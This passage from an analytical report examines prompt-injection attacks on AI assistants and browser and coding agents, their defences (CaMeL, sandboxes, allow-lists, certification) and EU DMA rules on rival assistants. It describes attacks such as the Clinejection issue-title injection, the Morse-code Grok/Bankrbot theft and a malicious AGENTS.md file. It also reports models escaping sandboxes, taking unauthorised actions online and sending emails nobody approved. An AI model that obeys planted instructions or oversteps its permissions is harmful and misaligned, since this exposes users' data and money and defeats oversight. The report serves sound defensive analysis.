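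The labels matter when the user's own request involves sending something. Suppose the user asks the assistant to move the meeting and send the draft to the person named in the invitation. The plan then includes an email, and the attacker can choose the address. The labels show that the address came from an outsider who isn't allowed to read the draft, so the interpreter can apply a rule that blocks the email. But the email still goes out if the file is labelled as readable by anyone, or if nobody has written a rule for that tool.

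*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injection attacks on AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of the tasks. That suggests the defence makes an assistant only modestly less useful for well-defined requests. The loss would probably be greater when the next step depends on what a stranger has written. If a user says "deal with the requests in my inbox", the planning model cannot write the program without reading the requests, and reading them would expose it to injected instructions again. CaMeL also checks its rules only when the program calls a tool, so it may stop a task halfway. *CaMeLoT* would add checks before the program runs.

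CaMeL does not guarantee that what the assistant tells its user is true. A planted instruction could still make the reading model leave something out of a summary, such as the contract deadline in the hacking contest.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the idea to several agents that work together and mentions other systems that track the flow of information or grant narrow privileges. All of them enforce security outside the model, so their protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

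### Limits in the operating system

An operating system can also limit the damage without redesigning the agent, by withholding a permission, running the agent in a sandbox or restricting where it can send data.

A browser could run its agent in an isolated window in which the user isn't logged in to anything. Atlas could not have opened the user's WhatsApp session there, and Comet would have found no unlocked password vault. But the agent couldn't answer the user's messages or shop with the user's account either. A compromise is to log the agent in only to the sites it needs for the current task, but this still leaves those accounts exposed.

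Companies sell agents with such limits. Anthropic released a sandbox along with Opus 5.5 and made it open source so that security teams can inspect it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). But a sandbox can have flaws. While testing Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners caught it reading files outside its sandbox, and found that Fable 5 had used the same exploit. No attacker was involved in either case, but if a model can find a way out on its own, an attacker may be able to make it use one.

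Lists of approved destinations have a similar weakness. PromptArmor's attack on Cowork sent the files through Anthropic's own service, which was on the approved list. VentureBeat reports that the attack worked with both the small Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. A better model didn't stop it because the fault was in the list. An internet address identifies a service but not the person who will receive the data, and EchoLeak got through an approved Microsoft address in much the same way. A phone maker could write narrower rules, such as allowing uploads only to the owner's account.

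Hard limits of this kind can still be worth having. In Zenity's attack on Atlas, the defences that relied on a model's judgement failed, while the block on Amazon's final purchase button held until the researchers bypassed it through Amazon's shopping assistant. Engineers can fix such a gap once they know about it, and the fix will work however the attack is worded. Perplexity's trouble with file addresses shows that fixing it may take more than one try.

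### What companies use, and whether they expect a complete fix

| Defence | What it does | Use in products | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes hijacking less frequent | Gemini and others | An attacker can keep rewriting the text |
| Filters on text | Make hijacking less frequent | Gemini, Claude Cowork, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Malicious text can look like ordinary office mail |
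| Action classifiers | Stop some hijacked agents from acting | Claude Code and Cowork, in auto mode | They can misjudge an action that looks routine |
| Confirmation prompts | Stop some attacks, if the user notices | Gemini, Siri AI | Attackers can disguise the request, and users may approve by habit |
| Separate planning and reading models | Cap the damage | Absent from Google's list for Gemini and Anthropic's account of auto mode | False values, missing rules, open-ended requests |
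| Narrow permissions and sandboxes | Cap the damage | Many products, to varying degrees | Whatever the agent may still do |
| Approved destinations | Cap the theft of data | Claude Cowork, Microsoft 365 Copilot | An attacker may use the same approved service |

The companies have relied most on defences that make attacks succeed less often, which interfere least with what an assistant can do. Those defences have improved a great deal, but as Nasr and colleagues point out, testing cannot prove that no successful attack exists. For a user deciding whether to connect a bank account, a firm limit on payments therefore matters more than a lower attack success rate in a system card.

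OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, and David C also thinks a complete fix may never come. SecurityWeek reports that Google does not claim its training will stop every adaptive attack. Google describes its defence of Gemini in Gmail and its other office software as a continuing search for new attacks.

In July 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was "very hard to prompt inject successfully", in a post that Willison quoted. His description fit the test results Anthropic had published by then. Less than two months later, the company reported that the stronger Shade attacker had succeeded against Opus 5 in nine out of ten attempts.

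## Do the demonstrations predict real attacks?

In nearly every attack described so far, researchers targeted their own accounts and stole their own fake secrets. The danger to ordinary owners depends on whether criminals use the same methods, how often they succeed and what their victims lose. By December 2026, there was good evidence that attackers were trying such attacks and a little evidence that some had succeeded, but apparently no confirmed case of anyone stealing an owner's data by hijacking a phone's built-in assistant.

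### Reasons to discount a demonstration

The public mostly sees successful attacks, because researchers who fail to hijack an assistant have little to present at conferences like Black Hat. Zenity did admit that it never got past the block on Amazon's purchase button, and the contest with 272,000 attempts recorded the failed ones too. But most demonstrations don't include a success rate.

Researchers also choose the conditions of their demonstrations. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes how an attacker could get a free flight from Varda, a fictional AI travel agent. The attacker works out which tools Varda has, then inserts fake tool results into the conversation so that Varda skips the payment check. The article explains the design mistake well, but it can't show whether any real travel company has made that mistake. In tests of real products, researchers still know what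 is in the mailbox and what the user is about to ask.

Many of the attacks no longer worked by the time the public heard of them. Google had stopped SafeBreach's notification attack more than six months before *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* (Jungco, 2026) reported it. The "millions" in that headline are people an attacker could have targeted, not known victims.

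Many of the firms that publish these demonstrations have a financial interest in the subject, including Zenity and SafeBreach, which both sell security products. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes how encrypted instructions made Grok, xAI's chatbot, leak full chat histories, and the same page offers a demonstration of Adversa's products. Akamai, which employs Amit, has bought LayerX, the company that used a browser extension to issue commands to Claude. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* ends with the name under which Zscaler's software detects the attacks it describes.

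These interests probably have more effect on which results a firm publishes, and how it describes them, than on whether the attack worked. Zscaler, for instance, tested an agent in a sandbox with no real money and called the result "measurable real-world impact". A firm that sells protection also has little reason to report that a product resisted all the firm's attacks. These are reasons to be wary of such firms' claims about how common or serious an attack is.

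### Reasons to take them seriously

The companies with the most to lose from these reports have often confirmed them. Perplexity reproduced the attack on Comet's file access, and Google, Microsoft and Apple changed their products in response to other reports.

The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes similar faults found by researchers at Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and a company called Largosoft. They attacked Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and an open-source browser agent with a planted product review. These agents give each button on a page an ID, and a language model relies on punctuation to tell where one item ends and the next begins. The review contained fake punctuation and the ID of a real button, so an agent clicked "Buy Now" instead of "Read More".

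This attack gives the agent false information about what it is clicking while it works on the user's request, whereas ordinary prompt injection gives it an order to obey. The Hacker News also writes that defences against plain injected orders now work well. That is fair for careless attacks, but it overstates how well the defences work against adapted attacks like those of Nasr's team.

In Shapira, Sap and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, files and a command line. Some of the researchers tried to cause trouble. The team, mostly from universities, also documented failures. This was a laboratory study, but the agents ran continuously and dealt with many people, which is closer to real use than a single rehearsed attack.

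The AI companies' own tests are even harder to dismiss as marketing by security firms. Anthropic published its own models' poor results against the stronger Shade attacker. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google gains nothing commercially from exaggerating Gemini's weakness, though it does gain from a general fear of rival assistants.

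The security firms sometimes publish findings that don't help their sales. For example, the summary of Bargury's talk says some browser makers set firm limits that made the attacks difficult.

All this makes it very likely that the faults are real, but it does not show that criminals exploit them.

### What attackers have planted on websites and in email

Google looked for injected instructions in an archive that captures 2 to 3 billion pages of the English-language web each month. It searched for common phrases such as orders to ignore previous instructions, had Gemini judge the intent of each suspicious passage, and then had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

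Many of the real injections were harmless. Some told AI systems to change their tone, and others tried to get a business recommended above its competitors. One site lured agents to a page that never finished loading. Only a few tried to steal data, and those attempts were crude. Google saw few of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025 and concluded that attackers were not yet using them at scale.

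The malicious group grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. This gives some support to Apple's claim that the risks are becoming more frequent. However, the figure measures attempts rather than successes, and the starting number may have been small. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a scan of websites cannot find hostile emails, invitations or notifications, which matter most for a phone assistant.

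Forcepoint, a security company, published ten examples from live websites in the same week. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, one told agents to send $5,000 through a PayPal link, another told them to delete files, and a third asked for "the secret API key", a credential that programs use to access a service. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* also reports injected text on the web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected that people were sharing tools. In August, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that criminals were developing such tools.

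The payment scam Zscaler found is more elaborate. A website offered documentation for a fake programming library and used search-engine tricks to attract agents looking for help with errors. It contained hidden instructions to fix an error by buying a $3 licence or sending a similar amount in cryptocurrency. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay without a spending limit, and tried it with 26 models. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

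The attacker's wallet had received money, but SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that none of the payments matched the small amount the site requested. Even a matching payment would not have proved that an agent sent it, because the site showed human visitors the same request. Zscaler's findings contain no confirmed victim, yet OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) records "financial losses" based on them.

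Criminals have tried email too. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a real phishing email that contained a malicious attachment for the human reader and hidden text for the reader's AI assistant. If the person ignored the email, the assistant's summary might present it as urgent. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. This attack needs much less access than most of the demonstrations, since the assistant only has to write a misleading summary that persuades the person to open the attachment.

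The same month, the firm Forever Security reported finding a malicious file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Coding agents treat files with this name as instructions from their user. This one contained instructions to install malware and steal the tokens that keep a user logged in. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the firm stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, and that the same trick worked in tests on Codex and Claude Code. The firm could not determine how the file got there but suspected a compromised website.

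### Two attacks that worked

Cline, an open-source AI coding tool with millions of installations, provides the closest thing to a direct test of whether demonstrations predict attacks. In December 2025 its maintainers set up a Claude-based agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could submit a report, and the agent could run commands.

Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) describes how an attacker could steal the credentials for releasing new versions of Cline. The attacker would file a bug report with a title instructing the agent to install a helper program. That program would plant files in storage that Cline's nightly publishing process also used, and use them to reach the credentials. Khan tested the injection on a copy of the project, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instruction every time.

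Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026 and sent three more messages over the next five weeks, but got no substantive reply. Khan published the attack on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent that day. It also tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the credential that was still valid to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw.

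Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) reconstructs the attack from public GitHub records. An unknown person copied the wording of the injection from Khan's test copy, which anyone could see, and used it on the real project on 28 January, twelve days before Khan's article appeared. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter proving a point, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the same account had been probing another company's test project.

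*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), an item on the technology site LWN, quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. The headline slightly overstates the estimate, since one machine can download a package more than once. There is no reported theft from the people who installed the package, but the attacker could have included malware just as easily.

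Cline ignored the report, and the staged attack worked on its real product within four weeks. This changes how much weight the sceptics' point about early fixes deserves. When a company fixes a demonstrated flaw quickly, a real attack may never follow, but that can be because the fix worked.

The other success was a theft. On 4 May 2026 an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X and got Grok to translate it. Grok's public reply was a plain English instruction to Bankrbot, an automated payment agent, to send 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB from a wallet linked to Grok's account, and Bankrbot sent them. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) puts the value at $155,000 to $200,000. A Bankrbot developer said that 80 percent had been returned, leaving roughly $31,000 to $40,000 missing. An earlier version of Bankrbot had ignored Grok's replies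 to prevent this, but the developers left that protection out when they rewrote the software. The AI Incident Database and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) both list the theft.

| Case | Did an attacker try it? | Did an agent obey? | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text on websites (Google, Forcepoint) | Yes, though many were pranks | Not reported | None reported |
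| Fake software licence (Zscaler) | Yes | Only in Zscaler's own test | None confirmed |
| Phishing emails (Barracuda) | Yes | Not reported | None reported |
| File in a Downloads folder (Forever Security) | Yes | In the firm's own tests; unclear on the customer's computer | No meaningful damage |
| Cline | Yes, probably a bug hunter | Almost certainly | About 4,000 unwanted downloads, no known theft |
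| Grok and Bankrbot | Yes | Yes | $155,000 to $200,000, mostly returned |

In both successful attacks, the agent responded to text that anyone could post publicly, and no user had to ask it for anything or approve the result. A phone assistant usually gives its owner more chances to intervene. Neither attack took photos or messages from a private individual.

Both also left public traces, one in a software registry and the other on a blockchain. But if a hijacked assistant copied a few emails from a private mailbox, the owner might never notice. The shortage of confirmed thefts from ordinary users is therefore weak evidence that none have happened. It is better evidence against large-scale theft, because millions of people already use agents connected to their mail, and thousands of emptied accounts would probably have led investigators to a common cause.

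Attackers may also have easier ways to make money. Google notes that they consider whether an attack is worth the effort, and that injection used to be difficult and unreliable. It expects more attacks as agents become more valuable targets and criminals automate their own work. Google makes both an assistant and defences for it, which may bias this forecast, but the reasoning is plausible, and the accompanying scan found little that was alarming.

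### Incident databases that count demonstrations

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Some entries record only a demonstration, so an entry is not necessarily independent confirmation that someone was harmed.

OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* calls the research Zenity presented at Black Hat a proof of concept, but classes the harm as "realized, not just potential" because the hijacked agent sent spam to WhatsApp contacts. Zenity's researchers set up that attack themselves. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* likewise treats SafeBreach's tests as an incident because someone had exploited the fault "in demonstrations".

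According to the entries, AI software wrote the summaries and the explanations of these classifications, and the OECD warns readers not to take them as its official views. The database is still useful for finding cases, since its entry on Grok describes a real theft. But counting its entries isn't a reliable way to estimate how often criminals hijack agents, because the count would include researchers' demonstrations.

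### When there is no attacker

Bologa mentions the *Nature* case, in which ChatGPT sent emails after being told to "continue", and then recommends testing whether assistants resist "such attacks". But the account mentions no attacker. The only instruction came from the user, and the agent interpreted it too broadly.

Because the researcher had not explicitly approved those emails, the case supports Apple's worry about assistants acting without their users' continuing oversight. It does not show whether a stranger could have chosen the emails' recipients or contents, so it does not support Apple's claim that attackers can take assistants over.

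Other stories of this kind vary in reliability. In September 2026 a Reddit user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account unasked. Hindustan Times, which reported the claim in *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online*, could not verify it, and the original post has disappeared. Summer Yue's account of losing control of OpenClaw is much better evidence, because she described her own mistake under her own name. Her account also shows that tests can underestimate a danger as well as exaggerate it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test mailbox.

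Bologa mentions two more serious cases from 2026. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion that investigators later traced to OpenAI models, which had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet. In a separate evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute found no harm from these actions. The tests used deliberately weakened safeguards, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary phone assistant would do.

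These failures will matter more as assistants ask for approval less often. Claude can now send email from a connected Gmail account without asking, if the user allows it. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* points out that "not every risk requires an attacker" and advises people to keep the default setting, which makes Claude ask first.

### Six questions for any demonstration

A reader who comes across a new demonstration can learn a lot from six questions.

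1. **Did the attack work on a product that people can actually get?** Zenity's attacks did. Akamai's fictional travel agent doesn't meet this condition, and RSAC attacked Apple's real model but none of the apps whose data it warned about.
2. **Were the settings the ones most people have?** 1Password's extension stayed unlocked by default, which made that attack more worrying. Zscaler's agent had no spending limit because Zscaler had set it up that way.
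3. **What did the user have to do?** Asking for a summary of recent emails is an everyday request. Installing a malicious app and turning on debugging is much less common.
4. **Did the data in question really leave?** Responsible researchers use fake secrets, so the passwords need not be real, but they should reach the researchers' server. Nassi's team called email theft critical after sending out one subject line.
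5. **Did the company confirm it?** A fix is strong confirmation. A refusal to fix is harder to interpret, because the company may accept that the attack works and still consider the behaviour intended.
6. **Has anyone else repeated it?** This is rare. Or Yair worked on both Gemini projects, so the second does not count as an independent repetition of the first.

The attack on Comet's files does well on all six criteria, if Perplexity's own reproduction counts for the last. The attack through Claude in Chrome does well on the first four, but Anthropic did not accept that it was a fault, and no outside team has published a replication. The Gemini notification attack does well on the product and on Google's confirmation, but less well on data, because it streamed video but took no files.

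A demonstration that does poorly on the last two questions can still predict a real attack. At the end of January 2026, Cline had not answered Khan and no other researcher had published a replication, but someone had already used the attack on the real project.

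## Does the risk justify keeping rival assistants out?

The European Commission has decided that the risk does not justify keeping rival assistants out of Android. Google must give them the same access as Gemini, but may set security conditions for the most sensitive parts. The Commission has made no such decision for the iPhone, where it has only turned down a proposal from Apple.

### What Google has to open

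The Android decision of 16 July 2026 covers 11 features, which the European Commission sorts into four groups. Many of these features are currently available almost exclusively to Gemini.

| Group | Feature | What it lets a rival assistant do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button | Open over whatever is on the screen and use it as context | No |
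| Invocation | Always-on wake word | Respond to its own spoken name, even when the screen is off | No |
| Context | Centralised access to app data | Search data that apps store on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Use screen contents, location and other signals to make suggestions unasked | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive a continuous stream from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
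| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Call functions that apps offer, such as sending a message or scheduling a meeting | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate apps by imitating the user in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings, for example turn off Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | System-level on-device models | Use models already on the phone, such as Gemini Nano | No |
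| Resources | On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models on the same terms as Google's | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working when the user is not looking at the app | No |

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary on the decision, counts 12 features. Its count seems to differ from the Commission's because it lists access to Google's own apps separately, while the Commission includes Gmail, Calendar, Drive and the others in structured on-device integration.

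The context features give an assistant private data and text written by strangers, and the action features let it do most of what a hijacker would want. In the example of the malicious meeting invitation, a rival assistant could read the invitation through centralised access and email the budget draft through structured integration. App developers can limit both features, because they choose which data and functions to offer. For screen automation, the Commission mentions the user's consent but no such choice for the developer.

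Google must provide all this free of charge, including on other manufacturers' Android phones. When it adds a function to one of the 11 features for its own services, it must give rivals that function at the same time. This supports part of Năsulea and Năsulea's warning about the more autonomous agents of 2028, since rivals' access will grow whenever Gemini's does.

The main dates are:

- **1 February 2027:** Google publishes draft terms for certification and consults on them.
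- **1 May 2027:** Google publishes the final terms and starts accepting applications.
- **1 August 2027:** This is the last date for opening the features, which should arrive with Android 18.
- **1 August 2028:** By this date, users must be able to have several assistants listening for different wake words, a change planned for Android 19.

The decision is binding but carries no fine, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). If Google ignored it, the Commission could open a separate case, in which fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

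### Consent, certification and suspension

Users decide which assistants to install and which features each may use. This protects them from a company that takes their data without permission, but it does little against prompt injection, because a hijacked assistant uses permissions the user has already granted.

Google is not allowed to make setting up a rival assistant needlessly cumbersome. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for Bruegel, Scott Morton (2026) traces similar wording in the draft to earlier cases in which platforms used burdensome permissions and warnings to defeat users' choices. If Google wants an extra confirmation prompt to protect people from hijacked rivals, the prompt will be much easier to justify under this rule when Gemini's users see it too.

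For the five restricted features, Google may admit only assistants that meet certain privacy, security and integrity standards. A rival can apply to Google or an approved independent certifier, and whichever it chooses must answer within four weeks. Google may not add commercial conditions.

Some of the standards that Wolters Kluwer quotes could cover prompt injection. An assistant may have to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and its developer may have to keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and monitor how well the assistant withstands them. Another condition is advanced reasoning that lets the assistant act autonomously on the user's intent. That could exclude a simpler assistant that might well be safer because it does less on its own.

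Bologa notes that Google's own services must meet the same conditions. This may be the most useful safeguard in the decision, because examining only rivals would have missed the attacks that Nassi's team and SafeBreach demonstrated against Gemini.

The European Commission added certification late. The draft in its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026) had no such scheme and would have opened many of the features by 1 January 2027. The final version gives Google about seven more months and much more control.

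After certification, Google can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that can cause users severe and immediate harm. It has to notify the provider, which can appeal, and there are rules for restoring access. The power to suspend could matter a great deal if someone found a text that reliably hijacked a popular assistant, since the same text could be sent to millions of people. But "practices" describes the conduct of a dishonest provider better than it describes a newly discovered weakness in an honest provider's model. Google would need to state clearly in its terms that such a weakness is enough to justify suspension.

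A Wolters Kluwer commentary raises the opposite concern, that Google could suspend competitors too easily. The measures do not say how strong the evidence for a suspension must be. The commentary compares the suspension power to Google's existing system for disabling apps remotely, which has sometimes flagged harmless ones.

Users can also opt out of certification for a particular assistant on their own phone. Google warns that scammers could exploit this, presumably by talking people through the setting. Bologa wants independent experts to test whether the safeguards can withstand such abuse, and says that opting out should leave ordinary permissions and the provider's legal duties in place. The opt-out lets users choose whom to trust, but it means that certification cannot protect everyone. How many people are left unprotected will depend heavily on the setting's design and warnings.

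### Microphone, camera and screen data

Six of the 11 features are open to any app without certification. The most disputed is ambient data. Google asked to restrict these six as well. The Commission refused, reasoning that rivals need only the access that Google's own services have, but Google may ask again.

Bologa objects that people may see the point of letting an assistant listen or look at their screen, but cannot tell how safely it will handle the information it collects. Apple (2026) had raised a broader objection in its May submission on the draft, arguing that requiring access for uses the gatekeeper does not pursue with its own services is a legal error.

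An uncertified assistant could also meet all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta without using any restricted feature, because a screen shows both private data and text from strangers, and an ordinary app can connect to the internet. The assistant could not send mail from the user's account, but if it displayed images from the web, an attacker might extract data through an image address, as Aim Labs did with EchoLeak. Background execution needs no certification either, so with the user's consent the assistant could keep working while the phone was in a pocket.

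On the other side, Android apps can already ask for the microphone and camera, and rivals will face the same rules on consent and awareness as Google. Rivals do not yet have the new access, and nobody has published an attack that uses it. Bologa suggests that the Commission publish its assessment of the safeguards for ambient data. If tests then revealed a specific harm that ordinary controls could not contain, Google could ask to restrict the feature, and the Commission would first consider milder options, such as giving apps less of the data.

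On 28 September 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision in full or in part (case T-639/26), according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The draft certification terms are still due in February.

### What counts as a necessary protection

Article 6(7) of the DMA lets a gatekeeper protect the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant and other features, but the measures must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the gatekeeper must justify them.

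If Google refused every rival assistant because attackers might hijack them, it would have to show that no milder measure would work and explain why it accepts the same danger in Gemini. In March 2025, when the Commission told Apple how to open the iPhone to other companies' headphones and watches, it said a gatekeeper cannot justify a measure merely by claiming that other companies can't be trusted because they aren't the gatekeeper, Wolters Kluwer reports. A general ban would therefore be very hard to defend, though Google could much more easily justify rejecting one assistant that failed a test Gemini had passed.

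It is less clear whether prompt injection threatens "integrity" at all. In the 2025 decision, the Commission said lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and the protection of users' data as justifications but chose integrity alone. When a hijacked assistant emails a budget draft to a stranger, the operating system still works as its makers intended, and only the user's data is exposed. A hijacked assistant that switched off security settings would fit the narrow meaning of integrity better, but most of the thefts researchers have demonstrated are closer to the email example.

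The Android decision avoids this problem by letting Google set privacy and security standards as well. Bologa also points to Article 8(1), which requires gatekeepers to obey privacy and cybersecurity law when they carry out their DMA duties. *Keeping the Gate*, however, argues that this blatantly contradicts the 2025 decision, under which a gatekeeper must not have discretion over which companies benefit from Article 6(7). Google will now run the certification scheme, approve the independent certifiers, revoke certificates and appoint the body that hears appeals.

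According to the commentary, the more likely explanation is that the Commission sees AI agents as a different kind of risk from headphones and watches. The demonstrations support that view because they include attacks that could not work on headphones, such as a stranger taking over an assistant by sending its owner a calendar invitation.

The risk justifies checking assistants, but not leaving so much of the checking to Google, which has a commercial reason to turn away its strongest competitors. Vague standards make it easier for Google to do so. The Commission can test whether a technical interface works as documented, but whether an assistant is "adequately hardened" is a matter of judgement. Outsiders will also see less than they would have under the draft, which required Google to supply publishable versions of all its progress reports. Google must now do so automatically only for the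 final report on each feature.

### Apple's Trusted System Agent

Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) describes the Trusted System Agent as an intermediary that would let other assistants safely use the same features as Siri AI. According to a Financial Times report quoted by Gruber, it would be a layer of software between the data on a phone and another company's model, so the rival could use personal information without getting full access to it. Apple first proposed it in November 2025. By July 2026 Apple had not built the software, and it wanted assurances from the EU before starting.

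The developer Kyle Howells, whom Tsai quotes, gives the example of a user who wants directions to a swimming place a friend recommended. With such a layer, the rival assistant would have to request a search of the messages through the layer and would receive only the result. Howells objects that Apple's model would then do the part of the work that requires intelligence, which would remove much of the advantage of a better model. Tsai also thinks the design would lock in the limits of Apple's technology and Apple's role as gatekeeper.

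The same restriction helps security. A hijacked rival assistant could leak the name of the swimming place but not the whole message history. However, if the friend's message contained a planted instruction and the layer passed on the original wording, the rival would still read that instruction. Apple's model would have to read the messages too, so an attacker could target that model instead.

An intermediary would offer much more protection if it also controlled actions. It could block transfers to recipients the user had not approved, and it could write every confirmation question itself so that a hijacked model could not alter it. Apple has not published enough about the design to show whether the intermediary would do either.

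Apple also hasn't suggested that Siri AI would go through the intermediary, which it presents as a way for other assistants to catch up with Siri AI. Tsai compares the intermediary to BrowserEngineKit, a framework that Apple provides for other companies' browser engines but does not rely on itself. Apple would have less reason to make the intermediary work well if Siri AI didn't use it, and it would not protect a Siri user who received a malicious invitation.

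The European Commission says it refused Apple's plan because Apple had no concrete proposal for giving rivals access that would comply with the law, an exemption of 18 months or more would be illegal, and the delay might have entrenched Apple in a new market. None of these reasons is that an intermediary would be unsafe or unlawful.

Gruber's account of the talks helps explain Apple's position. Apple asked the Commission whether an intermediary would comply if Apple built one. The Commission in effect told Apple to build the software first, then wait for a verdict after competitors had commented. Apple did not want to spend up to two years on a system just for the EU that the Commission might then reject.

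That is a reasonable complaint, and the Commission could address it by using the procedure from the Android case to define what an iPhone intermediary must do. In that case, it held technical meetings with Google, consulted other companies and set out the required measures within six months, without ruling on whether Google had broken the law. For the iPhone, Apple would have to supply the details that the Commission says are missing.

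Apple also has some grounds to object that it was refused 18 months while Google got more than 12, during which Gemini keeps its privileged access. But Google must deliver specified features by its deadline and report its progress, whereas Apple wanted to launch Siri AI first and give rivals access later, through software that did not yet exist.

### Which attacks each policy would prevent

| Policy | Hijacking of rival assistants | Hijacking of the built-in assistant | Does it bind both equally? |
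|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding rivals | Prevents attacks that depend on deep access to the phone | No effect | No |
| Withholding deep access from every assistant, as on EU iPhones now | Prevents the same attacks | Prevents attacks that depend on the withheld functions | Yes |
| Delaying rivals by 18 months | Prevents the same attacks until their access begins | No effect | No |
| An intermediary | Could limit what an attacker can read or do | No effect unless the built-in assistant uses it too | Apparently not, in Apple's plan |
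| Certification | Could keep out the weakest assistants and require firm limits | Could expose weaknesses if the assistant takes the same tests | Yes, under the Android decision |

Keeping rival assistants out does prevent some attacks. SafeBreach's notification attack, for example, could not reach Gemini on an iPhone. But the victims in that research were using Google's own assistant on Android, so keeping rivals off their phones would not have protected them.

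By withholding Siri AI from iPhones in the EU, Apple has ended up treating itself and its rivals alike there. This prevents attackers from hijacking Siri AI on those phones and is the most complete protection in the table, but users lose the whole product. Elsewhere, Apple excludes rivals by offering Siri AI while denying them the same access.

The 18-month delay would have helped only if something became safer in the meantime. Apple could have used the time to build and test its intermediary, and models might have become more resistant to injection. But Siri AI would have been exposed to injection from the first day, so the plan depended on the assumption that the danger was acceptable for Apple's assistant but not for the others. No published comparison supports that assumption.

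Certifying rival assistants would do more to fix the faults of makeshift access than excluding or delaying them. Rivals on Android would no longer need debugging tools. Running screen automation in a separate window should also make it harder for a malicious app to redirect an agent's taps, although nobody has tested this on the official feature. A certified assistant could still obey planted text, because no model resists it completely.

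None of these policies would have stopped the attacks on Comet, Microsoft 365 Copilot or Claude in Chrome, because those attacks reached private data through browsers and online accounts. Someone whose phone blocks a rival assistant from reading their stored messages can still connect that assistant to Gmail.

Opening phones to rival assistants adds some risk, even if every rival is as resistant as Gemini. A person who keeps two assistants active gives an attacker up to twice as many paths, and the rule on several wake words will encourage people to do this. The phone maker also cannot fix a rival's model. These risks justify setting conditions, allowing quick suspension and making unused assistants easy to turn off, but not shutting out all rivals while the built-in assistant keeps the same powers, because the published attacks give no reason to think the built-in one is safer.

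### Testing an assistant before it gets access

Bologa proposes three tests for an assistant that a user has asked to rearrange a meeting:

- a malicious invitation
- an attempt to transfer data to a service the user has not approved
- a calendar permission that the user has revoked.

The results should show which safeguards worked and which failed, but only the certifiers and the Commission should receive sensitive details. Google's assistant would take the same tests for comparable capabilities. Smaller companies could reuse recognised test results and would not have to copy Google's design.

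The malicious invitation mainly tests the model, so one attempt would show very little. An assistant that falls for 5 percent of such invitations would pass a single trial 95 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, a certifier would need about 300 trials without a failure, since 0.99^300 is just under 0.05. Those trials would still cover only the kinds of invitation tested. The certifier would also need a strong attacker that adapts, as Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 5 showed.

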